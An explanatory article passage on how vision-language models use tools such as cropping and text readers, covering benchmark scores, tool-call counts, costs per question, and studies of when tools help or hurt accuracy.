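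Tools did not eliminate perception errors in 2025, which still made up between 70 and 82% of the failures that Scale Labs analysed. Models also struggle to use several tools in a row. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making models combine many image operations in one task, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 51%.

### More calls, more cost

Human experts usually needed fewer than five tool calls for a VisualToolBench task. The model o3 made 16,116 calls, about 13 per task, and passed 13.7% of the tasks. GPT-5 made 10,212 calls, about eight per task, and passed more of them.

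Artificial Analysis found the same in November 2026, when it ran the 161 biology questions on newer models with its own harness. It scored more strictly, counting a question only if the model got it right in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, or 103 questions, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many calls per question. Across all the models it tested, Artificial Analysis reports that the more intelligent ones tend to call fewer tools. The gel example suggests a reason, since GPT-6 Astra could read the position of the spot from one enlarged copy and didn't need guide lines.

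The strict rule also separates models that score about the same on a looser count. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once in three attempts, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that works in a loop of many steps has many chances to act differently on the next attempt, so one success with tools is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

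Models that cannot take images can attempt these questions too. They receive the image files, Python and the text reader, but no tool for viewing pictures. Such a model can extract the printed labels from a gel and compare the brightness of its bands from the pixel values, much as Visual ChatGPT relied on captions. It has to know in advance what to look for, because it never gets an overall view of the picture.

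Prices differ far more than scores. A question cost $0.02 with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, and $1.77 with Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol, at $0.06, cost about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%. Lau and colleagues point out that drug screening can produce pictures of hundreds of thousands of samples. Asking one question about each of 100,000 pictures would cost about $6,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $177,000 with Grok 4.7.

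### Errors that tools introduce

A tool can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the two effects:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = P(\text{wrong alone}) \times P(\text{tool repairs}) - P(\text{right alone}) \times P(\text{tool spoils})$$

The more accurate a model is without tools, the more correct answers a tool can turn into wrong ones. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a tool that fixes half of its wrong answers adds 5 percentage points, but that gain disappears if the tool also makes 5.6% of the correct answers wrong.

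Ma and colleagues measured these effects in two open models that could crop and zoom, using six sets of questions about small details in large pictures. They tested each model without the tool, with the tool, and with the tool described in the prompt but calls forbidden. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Model | No tool | Description only | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, not trained on cropping | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
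| Qwen3-VL, trained on cropping | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

The tool description alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by almost 6 points, and letting the model use the tool did not recover them. Qwen3-VL gained 8 points from the tool but lost 13 when it had the description and could not call the tool. Part of that loss may come from the artificial ban, which stops a model that has learned to crop from taking its usual next step. Anyone running such a model would have the same problem if the cropping service failed.

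The team also trained both models further with the tool, using reinforcement learning, and tested them during training. More than 70% of the change in their performance also appeared when they were tested without the tool. Models that got the same training without the tool did about as well when tested without it (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL). Training mainly reduced the harm the tool did and hardly improved the models' ability to solve the hardest questions by cropping.

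To see why, two of the researchers went through questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong to the end. In 271 of 370 cases it had never called the tool, and in 82 of the 100 such cases they examined, it should have. In the other 99 cases it had called:

| What happened after the call | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cropped the wrong place | 52 |
| Cropped the right place, but answered wrongly | 37 |
| Cropped the right place, but the detail was still too small or unclear | 10 |

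*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports a related fault from an audit of six models on five sets of questions. Some models called a tool but gave an answer that did not depend on the result. Others used the result but planned their calls badly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the minority of cases in which the model called a tool when it needed one and used the result, so average accuracy can rise with tools even when many calls do nothing.

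### A hidden weakness or a division of labour?

Lau and colleagues treat the gains from tools as proof of a weakness. They argue that scientists answer these questions by looking, so a competent model should be able to do the same, and that a model that needs a hundred times as many tokens to read a gel has a gap in its perception. This is a fair description of the models, but it makes the task sound easier for people than it is. The experts who checked the questions took an average of 16 minutes on each one, including the time to write down their reasons. People also use aids for hard tasks, as the ImageNet labellers of 2020 did when they relied on a search tool and a long guide.

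In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell the two cases apart. They collected questions that a model failed alone but answered correctly with a tool's output. Then they ran the tool again on the picture as the encoder receives it, shrunk and then enlarged. If the tool still led to the right answer, the necessary detail was there and the model had failed to use it. If the tool failed too, the detail had been lost before it reached the model. A text reader would fail on the 23-pixel sign in the street photograph, so that question belongs to the second group. The gel question belongs to the first group for a model that receives the picture at full size, because the picture is only 412 pixels wide and enlarging it adds no detail.

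The researchers then trained two copies of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-VL, one with tools and one without, and tested both without tools. When the encoder had preserved the relevant detail, the copy trained with tools solved up to 19% of the questions that the other copy could not. When the encoder had lost the detail, the figure stayed near 2%, no more than noise would produce. The lost details were those smaller than about one encoder patch. When the researchers used larger pictures, the models learned to answer the lost-detail questions almost as well as the others. Cropping the street photograph is therefore a good use of a tool, at least until encoders take pictures at full size, but a better model could read the gel without enlargements and guide lines, as GPT-6 Astra nearly did.

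Cui and colleagues tried to teach a model to do the tools' work itself. They gave it a text reader, a chart parser and a detector, then withheld the tools more and more often during training. Whenever a call went unanswered, the model had to write what it expected the tool to return, and it was rewarded for coming close. By the end it needed no tools and ran 3.6 times as fast as when it used them. It averaged 74.3% on 11 tests, compared with 70.8% for a copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

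The best models that call tools still beat it on four of the 13 tests, and the two largest gaps are roughly where the theory would predict. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in pictures, it scored 81.2% and the best tool-calling model scored 88.2%. On V*, which asks about small objects in large photographs, it scored 85.2% and the best tool-calling model scored 88.2%.
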